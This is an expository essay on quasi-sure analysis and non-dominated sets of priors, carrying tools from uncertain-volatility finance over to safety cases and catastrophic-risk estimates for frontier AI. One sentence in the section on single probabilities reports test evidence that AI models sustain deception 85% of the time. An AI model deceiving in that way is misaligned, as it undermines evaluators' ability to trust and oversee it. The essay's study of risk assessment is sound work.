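# Quasi-Sure Analysis and Non-Dominated Priors for Catastrophic AI Risk

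## Background: priors, null events and safety cases

Quasi-sure analysis is a branch of probability theory for reasoning with many probability measures when no single measure determines which events are impossible. Mathematicians developed it mostly in the 2000s, for finance. A trader who does not know how much a price will fluctuate has to work with many models of the price, and price movements that are possible under one model may be impossible under another. A statement holds *quasi-surely* if it has probability one under every model in the collection.

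Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar problem. Some developers and some governments want each system to come with a written argument that it is safe enough, and the people who assess that argument may disagree about whether a given route to catastrophe exists. The mathematicians wrote about option prices, and writers on AI safety appear not to have adopted their tools, so anyone who wants to apply those tools to AI has to build the argument from two separate literatures.

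### Events, priors and expected value

A probability model starts with the set of all possible outcomes, called the sample space or scenario space. For one roll of a die, it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of outcomes, so "an odd number" is the event {1, 3, 5}. A probability measure assigns a number to each event, and Durham University's *Axioms of probability* lists the rules: no number is negative, the whole space gets 1, and if no two of several events can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The sum rule also covers an infinite sequence of such events. With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so an odd number has probability 1/2.

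The modeller chooses the scenario space. If that space contains only the six faces of a die, no measure on it assigns any probability, not even zero, to the die landing on its edge.

A *prior* is a probability measure someone holds before seeing the evidence in question. Suppose one gambler believes that a die is fair. Another suspects that the maker stamped a second 1 in place of the 6, so he assigns probability 2/6 to a 1 and 0 to a 6. Both gamblers use the same scenario space and obey the rules of probability.

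The expected value of a quantity is its average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The expected score on the die is 3.5 under the trusting gambler's prior and about 2.67 under the suspicious gambler's. If a six costs the player $600, the trusting gambler expects to lose $100 per roll and the suspicious gambler expects to lose nothing. If the penalty rises to $600 million, the suspicious gambler still expects to lose nothing, because any finite harm multiplied by a probability of zero is zero.

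### Null events

A *null event* of a prior is an event to which the prior assigns probability zero. If the prior is right, a null event never happens when rolling a die, but it can happen when the possible outcomes form a continuum.

StatLect's *Zero-probability events* uses the example of a number drawn from the interval between 0 and 1, where the probability of each sub-interval equals its length. The draw lands between 0.3 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. Each exact value has length zero and therefore probability zero, yet the draw always produces one of them. This is consistent because the sum rule covers only events that can be arranged in a sequence, and an interval contains too many values for that. The fractions in the interval can be arranged in a sequence, so together they have probability zero, even though there are infinitely many of them.

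Probabilists therefore say that a property holds *almost surely* if all the exceptions fit inside a null event. Under the uniform prior, the number drawn is almost surely not a fraction. For most purposes this lets them ignore null events, as long as they are using only one measure. Suppose a colleague thinks that the machine drawing the number jams half the time and then shows exactly 0.5. The event {0.5} is null under the uniform prior but has probability 1/2 under the colleague's, so we now have to say which prior "almost surely" refers to.

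In this literature, an event usually counts as "possible" under a prior if the prior gives it positive probability. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, under which the exact value 0.3 was also possible.

### Unknown odds and tail risk

Everything so far assumed that somebody could write down a prior. The economist Frank Knight doubted that this is always possible. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is close to unique. Economists now call this *Knightian uncertainty*. The distinction matters to businesses because one that knows the odds can average over many ventures and, as Knight put it, convert its losses into fixed costs.

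Knight then took back much of the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He held that it makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at stake, because people turn their opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. He added that sensible people seldom see a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. Read literally, this means the distinction matters least in a catastrophe. Later economists disagreed. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule under which a person holds several priors and judges each option by its worst expected utility across them, so not knowing the odds can change the choice.

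Catastrophes belong to the tail of a distribution, the part far from its centre. Extreme values have a vanishingly small probability in a thin tail but not in a heavy one, as IEEE's *Tail* explains. A *tail risk* is the risk of a rare and very bad outcome in the tail. Such outcomes can dominate an average. If an activity loses 1 unit in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a million units in the remaining case, the rare case supplies about 99.9% of the expected loss. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* also says that tail events can dominate an average, and adds that because they are so rare, we lack evidence about when they will happen or what form they will take. The part of the distribution that most affects the average is therefore the part that data constrain least, and a prior that assigns it zero probability removes it from the average entirely.

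### What a safety case contains

Engineers in other industries have long had to argue about rare disasters, and one way they do so is with a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases arose in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to assure safety by following set design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made developers look at the safety of the whole system. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until the developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, decides.

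A safety case has four parts, and a sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows what each might look like for an AI model.

- The objective states what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The sketch uses an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below certain capability thresholds.
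- The evidence supports the claims, for instance with results of capability tests, reports by outside testers who attack the system, and consultations with experts on where the thresholds belong.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch covers a model that anyone with a free account can reach through an online interface, with an allowance for one year of better prompting and tooling. Once improvements use up the allowance, the developer must write a new case.

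As models grow more capable, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to have to replace inability arguments with claims that safeguards would stop the harm, that the model reliably does not cause it, or that other AI systems have verified as much. Methods for supporting these claims are much less settled than methods for showing inability.

Critics of safety cases say they can create false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also expect the first AI safety cases to use qualitative objectives or stand-ins such as capability thresholds, and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk. Priors are already a problem at the qualitative stage, since somebody has to justify the thresholds, but the problem becomes hard to overlook when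 the objective is a number like 10⁻⁷ per year. That rate is one event in ten million years of operation, which is too rare for anyone to check by waiting.

### Why one probability is hard to come by

In aviation or insurance, probability estimates rest largely on past cases. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that our uncertainty here comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability is the wrong way to express that ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But you can be sure of only one star, which supports a confidence of just 1/6, and as many as four faces could have one, so the highest plausible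 chance is 4/6.

In the example, the hidden faces carry zero, one, two or three stars, so there are four candidate priors, which give a star probabilities of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6. Treating the four as equally likely and averaging them gives a single number, 5/12. Some method of getting a single number is always available, but 5/12 differs from 1/3, and nothing on the visible faces favours one method over the other.

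Suppose instead that all three visible faces were blank. The candidate priors then give a star probabilities of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. One candidate makes the star a null event and the other three do not, so they disagree about whether a star has any chance of coming up, whereas with a star in view they disagreed only about how often it would. A catastrophe that has never happened looks more like the die with only blanks in view.

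Measurements remove only some of the ignorance. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time in tests, but points out that experts may still not know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond. A stated probability also does not show how much evidence it rests on. One expert may say 0.25 after weighing a full body of evidence and finding that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Another may say 0.25 while thinking that 99.6% of the matter is unknown and that the remaining 0.4% splits one to three for and against catastrophe. In one study Lohn cites, two groups' estimates of the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe differed 250-fold, and it is hard to tell from the figures alone how much of that gap comes from differences in evidence.

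### Where the mathematics came from

The same difficulty arises in finance, in a more tractable form. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on a later price. The standard Black–Scholes model values it by assuming that the *volatility*, the size of the price's random fluctuations, is known, but traders do not know it. In *Pricing and hedging derivative securities in markets with uncertain volatilities*, Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1995) assumed only that volatility stays between a lowest and a highest value. They showed how to compute the highest and lowest option prices consistent with any path of volatility within that range. Terry Lyons also worked on this idea in the 1990s.

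These uncertain volatility models lacked a foundation. In the usual theory, the problem is to find the smallest starting sum that lets a trader almost surely cover an option's payoff by trading. "Almost surely" depends on a probability measure, but each volatility in the band has its own measure, and in general no single measure has null events that can be used for all of them. Denis and Martini (2006), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Pricing of Contingent Claims*, borrowed terms from capacity theory, a branch of analysis concerned with the size of sets. They called a set polar if it is null under every measure in the family, and required the trader to cover the payoff quasi-surely, that is, everywhere outside a polar set. This also let them treat options whose payoff depends on the whole history of the price, not only its final value.

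In the standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, a probability measure comes first and an expected value is an integral computed from it. Shige Peng's *G-Expectation, G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus of Itô Type* (2006) instead defines the expectation directly from a modified heat equation, with no probability space given in advance. The result, *G-expectation*, is a worst-case average over a range of volatilities. Peng presented the work at a workshop in Evry in July 2006, met Laurent Denis there, and learned of Denis's paper with Martini.

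The economists Larry Epstein and Shaolin Ji then brought both strands into the theory of choice in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* (2011). Earlier continuous-time models of a decision-maker with many priors had assumed that all the priors agree about null events. Epstein and Ji attributed this assumption to technical convenience, because the available methods needed one underlying probability space. Those methods let the priors differ only about a process's drift (its average direction). When volatility is uncertain, the priors "disagree about which scenarios are possible". Some readers had objected that volatility is easy to estimate from data. Epstein and Ji replied that this assumes a stationary environment, in which the future is tied closely to the past.

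*Arbitrage and duality in nondominated discrete-time models* (2013) extended the approach by proving versions of basic asset pricing theorems for trading at discrete dates, treating each measure in the family as a possible model of the stocks. Carassus (2021) added further tools for pricing in *Quasi-sure essential supremum and applications to finance*.

Avellaneda and colleagues suggest that a trader who is uncertain about volatility can set a band for it from the extremes of current option prices or of past volatility. An AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes. It may have several defensible priors, one of which gives some route to disaster a small probability while another gives it zero. The developer then needs a way to decide what to report.

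## How priors can disagree about what is possible

Mathematicians classify disagreements about what is possible by comparing the null events of the priors involved.

### Comparing two priors

The trusting gambler thinks the die is fair, while the suspicious gambler thinks a second 1 has replaced the 6.

A prior Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a prior P if every event that is null under P is also null under Q. The suspicious gambler's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the trusting gambler's, because the trusting gambler's only null event is the empty one, in which no face comes up, and that event is null under every prior. The reverse is false, because a six is null under the suspicious prior but not under the trusting one.

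When Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, you can recover Q by multiplying P's probability for each outcome by a weight. Here the weights are 2 for a 1, 0 for a 6, and 1 for everything else. Mathematicians call this weighting a *density*, and the Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that one exists whenever absolute continuity holds. No weights recover the trusting prior from the suspicious one, because the suspicious prior assigns probability zero to a 6, and no number multiplied by zero gives 1/6.

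Two priors are *equivalent* if they have the same null events. A gambler who thinks the die is loaded, but still gives a six a probability of one in a thousand and every other face a positive probability, has a prior equivalent to the trusting gambler's. Two priors are *mutually singular* if some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. For example, a gambler certain that every face shows a 1 and a gambler certain that every face shows a 6 have mutually singular priors. The trusting and suspicious gamblers' priors are far from mutually singular, because both give positive probability to the faces 1 to 5.

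### Domination

A set of priors is *dominated* if every prior in it is absolutely continuous with respect to the same measure. Each prior then has a density with respect to that measure, and any event with measure zero has probability zero under every prior.

The dominating measure has to be *sigma-finite*, meaning that one can cut the scenario space into a sequence of pieces that each have finite measure. It need not belong to the set of priors or be a probability measure. Length on the real line is sigma-finite because the line, though infinitely long, splits into intervals of length 1. Counting measure, which assigns to each event the number of outcomes in it, is not sigma-finite on a continuum. If the definition allowed it, every set of priors would be dominated, because the only null event under counting measure is the empty one. Requiring a probability measure would give the same definition,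 since one can rescale a sigma-finite dominating measure on each piece so that the total is 1, without changing the null events.

Some economists, including Epstein and Ji, write "undominated" for a set of priors that no such measure dominates. The word has an unrelated meaning in decision theory, where an *undominated option* is one that no alternative beats in some state of the world while doing at least as well in all the others. That definition compares payoffs, and it applies even to someone with only one prior.

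With these terms we can separate three grades of disagreement.

| Disagreement | Null events | Dominating measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| About numbers only | The same for every prior | Any prior in the set | A fair die and a loaded die that can still land on every face |
| About possibility, with a dominating measure | Not the same for every prior | Exists | The trusting and suspicious gamblers |
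| About possibility, without a dominating measure | Not the same for every prior | None | Coins of every bias, tossed forever |

### Point masses on a scale of severity

Suppose the severity of an accident is a number between 0 and 1. For each such number x, take the prior that assigns probability 1 to severity x, known as the *point mass* at x. *Can the $L^1$-$L^\infty$ duality be restored …?* (Klein and Köstenberger, 2026) uses point masses as its simplest example.

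No probability measure dominates this set. Suppose that one did, and call it M. The point mass at x gives the event "severity is exactly x" probability one, so M must give every severity a positive probability. But M can give a probability above 1/2 to at most one severity, above 1/3 to at most two, above 1/4 to at most three, and so on, because the total cannot exceed 1. Every severity with positive probability belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so all of them could be arranged in a list. The numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be arranged in a list, so M cannot exist.

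The example works even without certainty about an exact severity, which hardly anyone has. Recall the machine that draws a number uniformly but may jam. For each x, take the prior under which the machine jams half the time and shows exactly x when it does. Any two of these priors share the uniform half, so they are not mutually singular. But each gives its own x a probability of at least 1/2, so the same counting argument rules out a dominating measure. A set of priors can therefore be non-dominated even when any two of them agree about most of what can happen.

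### Coins tossed forever

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, work with coins of every bias. Each p between 0 and 1 has its own prior, under which the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability p. Under this prior, a particular sequence with n₁ heads and n₀ tails has probability pⁿ¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁰.

Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and the fair coin gives each one probability 1/1,024, so its prior dominates the whole set. If we leave out the two extreme coins, which always land the same way, all the remaining priors are equivalent, though the probabilities they assign can differ greatly. Ten heads in a row is nearly 4,800 times as likely with a bias of 0.7 as with a bias of 0.3, but both priors give it positive probability. The domination and equivalence also hold for a thousand tosses or a billion.

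It stops being true if the tossing never ends. By the strong law of large numbers, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states for such infinite sequences, the share of heads under bias p converges to p with probability one. The sequences whose share of heads converges to 0.3 have probability one under the 0.3 coin and zero under the 0.7 coin, so the two priors are mutually singular. Every bias has its own set of sequences whose share of heads converges to that bias, and these sets do not overlap because a share cannot converge to two different numbers. The counting argument from the severity scale applies to these sets as it did to single severities, so no measure dominates all the coins.

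Two priors can agree about what is possible at every finite length and still disagree completely in the limit, even though the probabilities of finite beginnings determine the whole prior. The likelihood ratio shows how. After 1,000 tosses with 300 heads, the record is about 10¹⁴⁷ times as likely under the 0.3 coin as under the 0.7 coin. That factor is finite, so the record excludes neither coin, but if the 0.3 coin is the true one, the factor grows without bound as the tosses continue.

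Klein and Köstenberger show that the argument for coins also covers any model whose parameters an observer could determine with certainty from an endless record, even if the observations are not independent. In many such models, the priors have a dominating measure for every finite record but not for the whole process.

### Two volatilities

With volatility, the disagreement appears within a fixed period. If the random part of a price has constant volatility σ over one year, its change over each of n equal steps follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/n. The sum of the squared changes has mean σ² and standard deviation σ²√(2/n), so it varies less as the steps get shorter.

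Suppose one prior sets volatility at 10% a year and another sets it at 20%, so σ² is 0.01 under the first and 0.04 under the second. With monthly steps, the sum of squared increments over a year is typically 0.01 ± 0.004 under the first prior and 0.04 ± 0.016 under the second, so an observer could occasionally confuse them. With 252 daily steps, the margins shrink to about 0.0009 and 0.0036. As the steps become infinitely short, the sum converges to the *quadratic variation* of the path, which equals σ² with probability one. The event "quadratic variation is 0.01" therefore has probability one under the first prior and zero under the second.

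Epstein and Ji use this example, and Vorbrink's *Financial Markets with Volatility Uncertainty* (2010) gives a version in which the volatilities change over time. If a trader knows only that volatility is constant and between 10% and 20%, each value in that range has its own set of paths, and the counting argument again rules out a dominating measure.

Unlike volatility, drift doesn't affect the quadratic variation. A drift of 5% a year adds 0.05/n to each step, which directly contributes 0.0025/n to the sum of squares. That contribution vanishes as the steps get shorter, and so does the drift's effect through the cross terms. By Girsanov's theorem, two priors with the same constant volatility and different constant drifts are equivalent over any fixed period. In Klein and Köstenberger's model, where both drift and volatility are uncertain, each volatility has its own region of paths, which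 all the drifts share.

This is why methods that need a dominating measure can handle uncertainty about drift but not about volatility. Vorbrink objects that a reference measure fixes which events have probability zero, so the decision-maker "has perfect knowledge about sure events". In 2010, he cited the trouble with Greek government bonds as evidence that investors lack this knowledge.

Each of these examples lacks a dominating measure only because its scenario space is infinitely detailed. A sceptic could reasonably object that this is an idealisation, since nobody measures severity to infinitely many decimal places, tosses a coin forever or records a price at every instant. If the trader sees only daily prices, all the volatilities in the band give equivalent priors. Some economists have made the related suggestion that little is lost by working only with equivalent models if non-equivalent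 ones are easy to tell apart from data. Epstein and Ji reject this because it assumes a stationary environment.

### Why a list of priors always has a dominating measure

The examples need infinite detail because any set of priors on a finite or countably infinite scenario space is dominated. If the space has N outcomes, the measure that gives each outcome probability 1/N has no null event except the empty one, so it dominates every prior on the space. If the outcomes form an infinite list, giving them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also defines a measure that dominates every prior. An analyst who sorts accidents into "none", "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" therefore cannot produce a non-dominated set, however many priors she considers.

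A similar construction works when the list consists of priors and the scenario space is as rich as you like. Take priors P₁, P₂, P₃, … and form the mixture

M = ½P₁ + ¼P₂ + ⅛P₃ + …

The weights add up to 1, so M is a probability measure. Suppose that M(A) = 0 for some event A. M(A) is a sum of nonnegative terms, so each term must be zero. Since the weights are positive, A is null under every prior in the list, so M dominates the list. For a finite list, equal weights are enough.

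Ten experts can disagree about what is possible, and two of them can even have mutually singular priors, but the ten priors always form a dominated set. Their average dominates them, and its null events are exactly those to which all ten experts give probability zero. If an event has probability q under the average, no expert gives it more than 10q. With ten million experts, the average still dominates the priors, but the bound weakens to 10,000,000q.

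By the *Halmos–Savage theorem*, which Paul Halmos and L. J. Savage proved in 1949, a set of priors is dominated if and only if it contains a finite or infinite sequence of priors whose mixture dominates the whole set. *The Theorem of Halmos and Savage under Finite Additivity* (2014) uses a mixture with weights based on the same halving sequence, and extends the result to measures that obey the sum rule only for finitely many events at a time.

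One half of the theorem is immediate, since a mixture that dominates the set is itself a dominating measure. For the other half, let μ be a probability measure that dominates the set. Each prior then has a density against μ, and we call the part of the scenario space where that density is positive the prior's region. Choose a list of priors whose regions together cover as much of the space, measured by μ, as any list can. Any other prior's region must lie inside the covered part, except for a μ-null piece, since otherwise adding that prior to the list would cover more. An event that is null under every prior on the list overlaps the covered part only in a μ-null piece, so it is null under every prior in the set.

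The theorem makes it easy to recheck the severity scale. Any list of point masses leaves out some severity y. The event "severity is exactly y" is null under every prior on the list, but it has probability one under the point mass at y, which also belongs to the set. No list therefore has the same null events as the whole set, so the set is non-dominated.

### How ten opinions can become a non-dominated set

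An analyst can still reach a non-dominated set from a small panel by treating the panel's opinions as the ends of a range. Epstein and Ji describe someone whose expert econometricians give her two volatility models that fit the data about equally well. Giving each model probability 1/2 would mean being certain that one of the two is right. Epstein and Ji suggest admitting every volatility process that stays between the two, because other approximations may fit just as well. This turns two priors into uncountably many, and no single measure dominates them all.

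Averaging the two original priors would not have allowed the values in between. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of two coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7. If someone picks one at random and tosses it forever, the long-run share of heads is either 30% or 70%, and a share of 50% has probability zero. To get 50%, they would have to pick a coin afresh before every toss, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. An average of two experts' priors therefore excludes every long-run frequency that both experts exclude, including the midpoint between their estimates. Whether a set of opinions is dominated depends on whether the analyst includes only the opinions people gave or also those in between, which is a judgement about how much the experts know.

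### A prior over the priors

Mathematicians prefer to have a dominating measure because it guarantees that any collection of random quantities with a common upper bound also has a least upper bound, up to null events, and that some sequence from the collection determines it. Liebrich, Maggis and Svindland (2020), in *Function Spaces under Model Uncertainty*, prove that these two properties hold together only if the set of priors is dominated. Without a dominating measure, combining different priors' versions of a quantity into a single quantity is a separate problem. Klein and Köstenberger solve it for a broad class of models by adding events to the scenario space's original collection.

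A Bayesian may find it simpler to put a prior on the coin's unknown bias, average over it, and work with the single resulting measure. Suppose someone draws the bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses that coin forever. The mixture gives a particular sequence of n₁ heads and n₀ tails the probability n₁! n₀! / (n₁ + n₀ + 1)!. For example, three heads in a row have probability 1/4, compared with 1/8 for a fair coin.

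Under this mixture, the long-run share of heads equals the drawn bias, so it is uniformly distributed and has probability zero of being exactly 0.3. But under the 0.3 coin's prior, the long-run share is 0.3 with probability one, so that prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. The same holds for every other bias, so the mixture does not dominate any of the individual coins' priors.

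The coin that never lands heads shows how this can mislead. Under the mixture, the probability of seeing no heads in n tosses is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. Someone with the uniform prior is therefore certain that heads will come up eventually, even though one of the coins she started with can never produce it. She can fix this by giving positive probability to a bias of exactly zero, but that fixes the problem only for that bias. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many biases, so by the counting argument no prior can fix the problem for all of them.

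A Bayesian can fairly reply that this hardly affects predictions. The uniform mixture gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so it works as a dominating measure for any amount of data a person could collect. It also gives probability 0.002 to a long-run share of heads between 0.299 and 0.301. The problem arises with claims about the whole infinite sequence that are meant to hold for every coin. For example, the claim that the long-run share of heads is irrational holds almost surely under the mixture, because the rational numbers together have probability zero, but it is almost surely false for the coin with bias 3/10. A claim covers every coin only if it has probability one under each of them separately, which means that its exceptions form a polar event.

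## Quasi-sure statements: claims that hold under every prior

In the example of coins tossed forever, the share of heads converges to some limit with probability one under every prior, but that limit is 0.3 with probability one under only one of them. To work with claims that hold under every prior, mathematicians need a way to measure an event's size against the whole set of priors.

### Upper probability

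The *upper probability* of an event A is the highest probability that any prior P in the set gives it:

c(A) = sup P(A)

The symbol "sup" (supremum) also covers cases where the probabilities assigned by the priors come arbitrarily close to a highest value without reaching it. The *lower probability* of A is the corresponding lowest value, which equals 1 − c(not A). If three reviewers assign a failure the probabilities 0, 0.001 and 0.02, its upper probability is 0.02 and its lower probability is 0.

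Denis, Hu and Peng (2008), in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*, list the properties that make the upper probability c a *Choquet capacity*. It lies between 0 and 1, and it never falls when the event gets larger. The upper probability of a union of events, even an infinite sequence of them, is at most the sum of their upper probabilities. If a sequence of events grows towards A, their upper probabilities rise to c(A).

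The upper probability c is not additive. When the priors are the point masses on the severity scale, the lower half of the scale, the upper half, and the whole scale each have upper probability 1.

Upper probabilities also do not determine worst-case averages. Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, gives this as a technical reason for building his theory on expectations. Suppose an accident can be absent, minor or major, with harm of 0, 6 or 12. One panel holds three priors, which give these outcomes the probabilities (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A larger panel also holds the other three orderings of the same numbers. In both panels each outcome has upper probability 1/2 and each pair of outcomes has 5/6, so the two capacities are identical. But the highest expected harm is 7 in the small panel and 8 in the large one, under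 the prior (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

### Polar events

An event is *polar* if it is contained in an event with upper probability zero, and a claim holds *quasi-surely* if its exceptions form a polar event. A quasi-sure claim therefore has lower probability one. Upper probability one is a much weaker condition, as *Quantitative Driver-Only Capacity Cores and Simultaneous Scalar Itô Flows* (2025) points out. For example, when the priors are the point masses, "severity is exactly 0.3" and "severity is not exactly 0.3" both have upper probability one.

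The event "severity is exactly 0.3" also shows that a single prior can keep an event from being polar. All but one of the uncountably many point masses make it a null event, but the remaining one gives it upper probability 1. Cohen (2011) notes in *Quasi-sure analysis, aggregation and dual representations of sublinear expectations in general spaces* that the only polar event under the point masses is the empty one. A quasi-sure claim must therefore be true in every scenario. If the set instead holds a single prior, polar events are the null events and "quasi-surely" means "almost surely".

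Uncertain volatility lies between these extremes. Suppose volatility stays between 10% and 20% a year. Denis and Martini construct a single random quantity that equals the quadratic variation under every prior in such a band. They show that it quasi-surely does not exceed the upper bound set by the band, which here is 0.04 over a year. The scenario space includes paths with larger quadratic variation, but every prior in the band assigns them zero probability.

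Some familiar results still hold with many priors. The union of a sequence of polar events is polar, so you can ignore all of them at once. The Borel–Cantelli lemma also carries over. If the upper probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then quasi-surely only finitely many of the events happen. For instance, if the upper probability of an accident in year n is at most 1/n², then quasi-surely only finitely many years have an accident. The proof applies the ordinary lemma under each prior separately. Problems can arise with results that need all the priors at once.

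### Upper probability can stay high while the event vanishes

If a sequence of events shrinks to the empty event, their probabilities under any single prior fall to zero, but their upper probabilities over a set of priors may not. For example, suppose the set consists of all point masses on severities in (0, 1], and consider the events "severity is at most 1/n". Any severity x in this range exceeds 1/n once n is large enough, so the events shrink to the empty event, and the point mass at x eventually gives them probability zero. But for every n, the point masses at severities of 1/n or less give the event probability 1, so the upper probability stays at 1.

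The problem arises only for shrinking events, where we take a supremum over the priors and an infimum over n, and the order of the two can change the result. For growing events we take a supremum over both, so the order makes no difference.

Dominated sets can have this problem too. There are countably many point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a single measure dominates them, but each of these events still has upper probability 1. Some economists treat continuity along shrinking events as an axiom about choice behavior, and mathematicians still state it as a separate assumption, as *On the Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (2026) does.

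The failure can leave a regulator without a useful limit on harm. For each whole number k, take a prior that gives probability 1/1,000 to an accident with exactly k deaths and the remaining probability to no accident. Each prior gives probability zero to more deaths than its own k. But across all the priors, the upper probability of more than m deaths is 1/1,000 for every m, so no number of deaths is high enough to bring the upper probability of exceeding it below one in a million. In reality, deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but a limit that high is of little use to the regulator.

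*Law of large numbers for non-additive measures* (2008) explains the missing probability with a result about sets of measures that contain all their limits (in a technical sense called weak-star compactness). The measures need to obey the sum rule only for finitely many events. For such a set, upper probability is continuous exactly when every member also obeys the sum rule for infinite sequences of events. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on move towards a severity of 0, which is outside the scenario space. Any event-by-event limit of them gives probability 1 to every event "severity is at most 1/n" but probability 0 to their empty overlap, which violates the infinite sum rule.

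A partial remedy is to require the set of priors to be *weakly compact*. Roughly, this means that every sequence of priors has a subsequence that approaches some prior in the set, judged by the averages of bounded continuous quantities. Denis and colleagues show that upper probability is then continuous along shrinking closed events (events that include their own boundary). Suppose we add severity 0 and its point mass to the example. The closed intervals from 0 to 1/n now shrink to the single severity 0, which has upper probability 1, so continuity holds. Without 0, the intervals are no longer closed, and they shrink to the empty set while keeping upper probability 1. In finance, Denis and Martini get the compactness they need from a ceiling on volatility, once limits are added to the set. It is less clear what would serve the same purpose for AI risk.

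### Separate answers that do not combine

Many quantities in probability theory are constructed from a single prior, so a set of priors gives a family of quantities, one for each prior. In *Quasi-sure Stochastic Analysis through Aggregation*, Soner, Touzi and Zhang (2011) ask when a single quantity, called an *aggregator*, can replace the family. An aggregator must equal each prior's version with probability one under that prior.

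We can always aggregate the versions for two mutually singular priors by using each prior's version on its own region of the scenario space. With uncountably many priors, an aggregator may not exist even if every pair of versions is compatible. Soner and colleagues give an example with two volatilities, and *Quantitative Driver-Only Capacity Cores* gives a simpler one, set on a square, that we can describe with valves.

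Suppose a machine has two valves, and each fails at some pressure between 0 and 1. For every number a in that range, there is an analyst who thinks one of the valves fails at exactly a. She considers both valves equally likely to be that one, and thinks the other fails at a uniformly random pressure. We want a single formula that takes the two failure pressures, x and y, and, for every a, returns a with probability one under analyst a's prior.

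A formula can easily satisfy any two analysts, a and b, because the only readings that fit both are (a, b) and (b, a), and both analysts give those readings probability zero. No formula can satisfy every analyst at once. Analyst a needs the formula to return a for almost every reading whose first pressure is a. Since this applies to every a, the formula must return x on almost the whole square. By the same reasoning about the second valve, it must also return y on almost the whole square. It can do both only on the diagonal x = y, which has zero area.

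In *Arbitrage-free modeling under Knightian Uncertainty*, Burzoni and Maggis (2019) describe markets where traders with different priors may all agree that a riskless profit is available but disagree about which trading strategy would earn it. Whether a single strategy can earn it under every prior may depend on a technical choice about what information traders can use. Burzoni and Maggis argue that a market's soundness should not depend on that choice, so they exclude such markets even when no single strategy works under every prior.

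Conditional expectations, which are averages updated on some information, also cause problems because each prior determines them only up to null events. Suppose the harm is zero in every scenario and we learn the exact severity. Under the point mass at x, any function that equals 0 at x is a correct conditional expectation of the harm, whatever its values elsewhere. So for each x, we can choose the function that is 0 at x and one million everywhere else. If we then take the highest value across the priors as the worst case, it is one million at every severity, even though the harm is always zero.

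The *essential supremum* of a family of random quantities is the smallest random quantity that is almost surely at least as large as each of them. Under a single prior it always exists, but it can differ from the maximum taken scenario by scenario. For example, suppose severity has a uniform prior and the family contains, for each severity x, a quantity that equals 1 at x and 0 elsewhere. Each quantity is almost surely 0, so the essential supremum is 0, even though the maximum in every scenario is 1.

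If the priors are all the point masses, an essential supremum may not exist. Suppose S is a set of severities too irregular to be an event, and consider only the quantities for severities in S. An upper bound must be at least 1 everywhere on S. Since S is not an event, any event that contains S also contains some other severity. Removing that severity leaves a smaller event that still contains S, so there is no smallest upper bound.

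### Repairs that restrict the quantities or the priors

Denis and Martini's repair, which Peng's approach largely matches, keeps only *quasi-continuous* quantities. A quantity is quasi-continuous if, for any tolerance ε > 0, it is continuous outside some open set with upper probability below ε. This works because continuous quantities have one definition for all priors, and so do their limits. Under weak compactness, it also restores some of the lost continuity. Denis and colleagues prove that if quasi-continuous quantities with well-behaved tails decrease to a limit, their worst-case averages decrease to that of the limit.

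On the severity scale from 0 to 1, only continuous quantities are quasi-continuous, because every nonempty set has upper probability 1 under the point masses and so none can be removed. This excludes "1 if severity is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise", which is the sort of quantity a safety threshold uses. In the volatility setting, *Generalized Wishart processes under nonlinear expectation* (2026) notes that stopping times are not quasi-continuous in general. A stopping time is a moment determined by what has happened so far, such as the first time a price crosses a limit.

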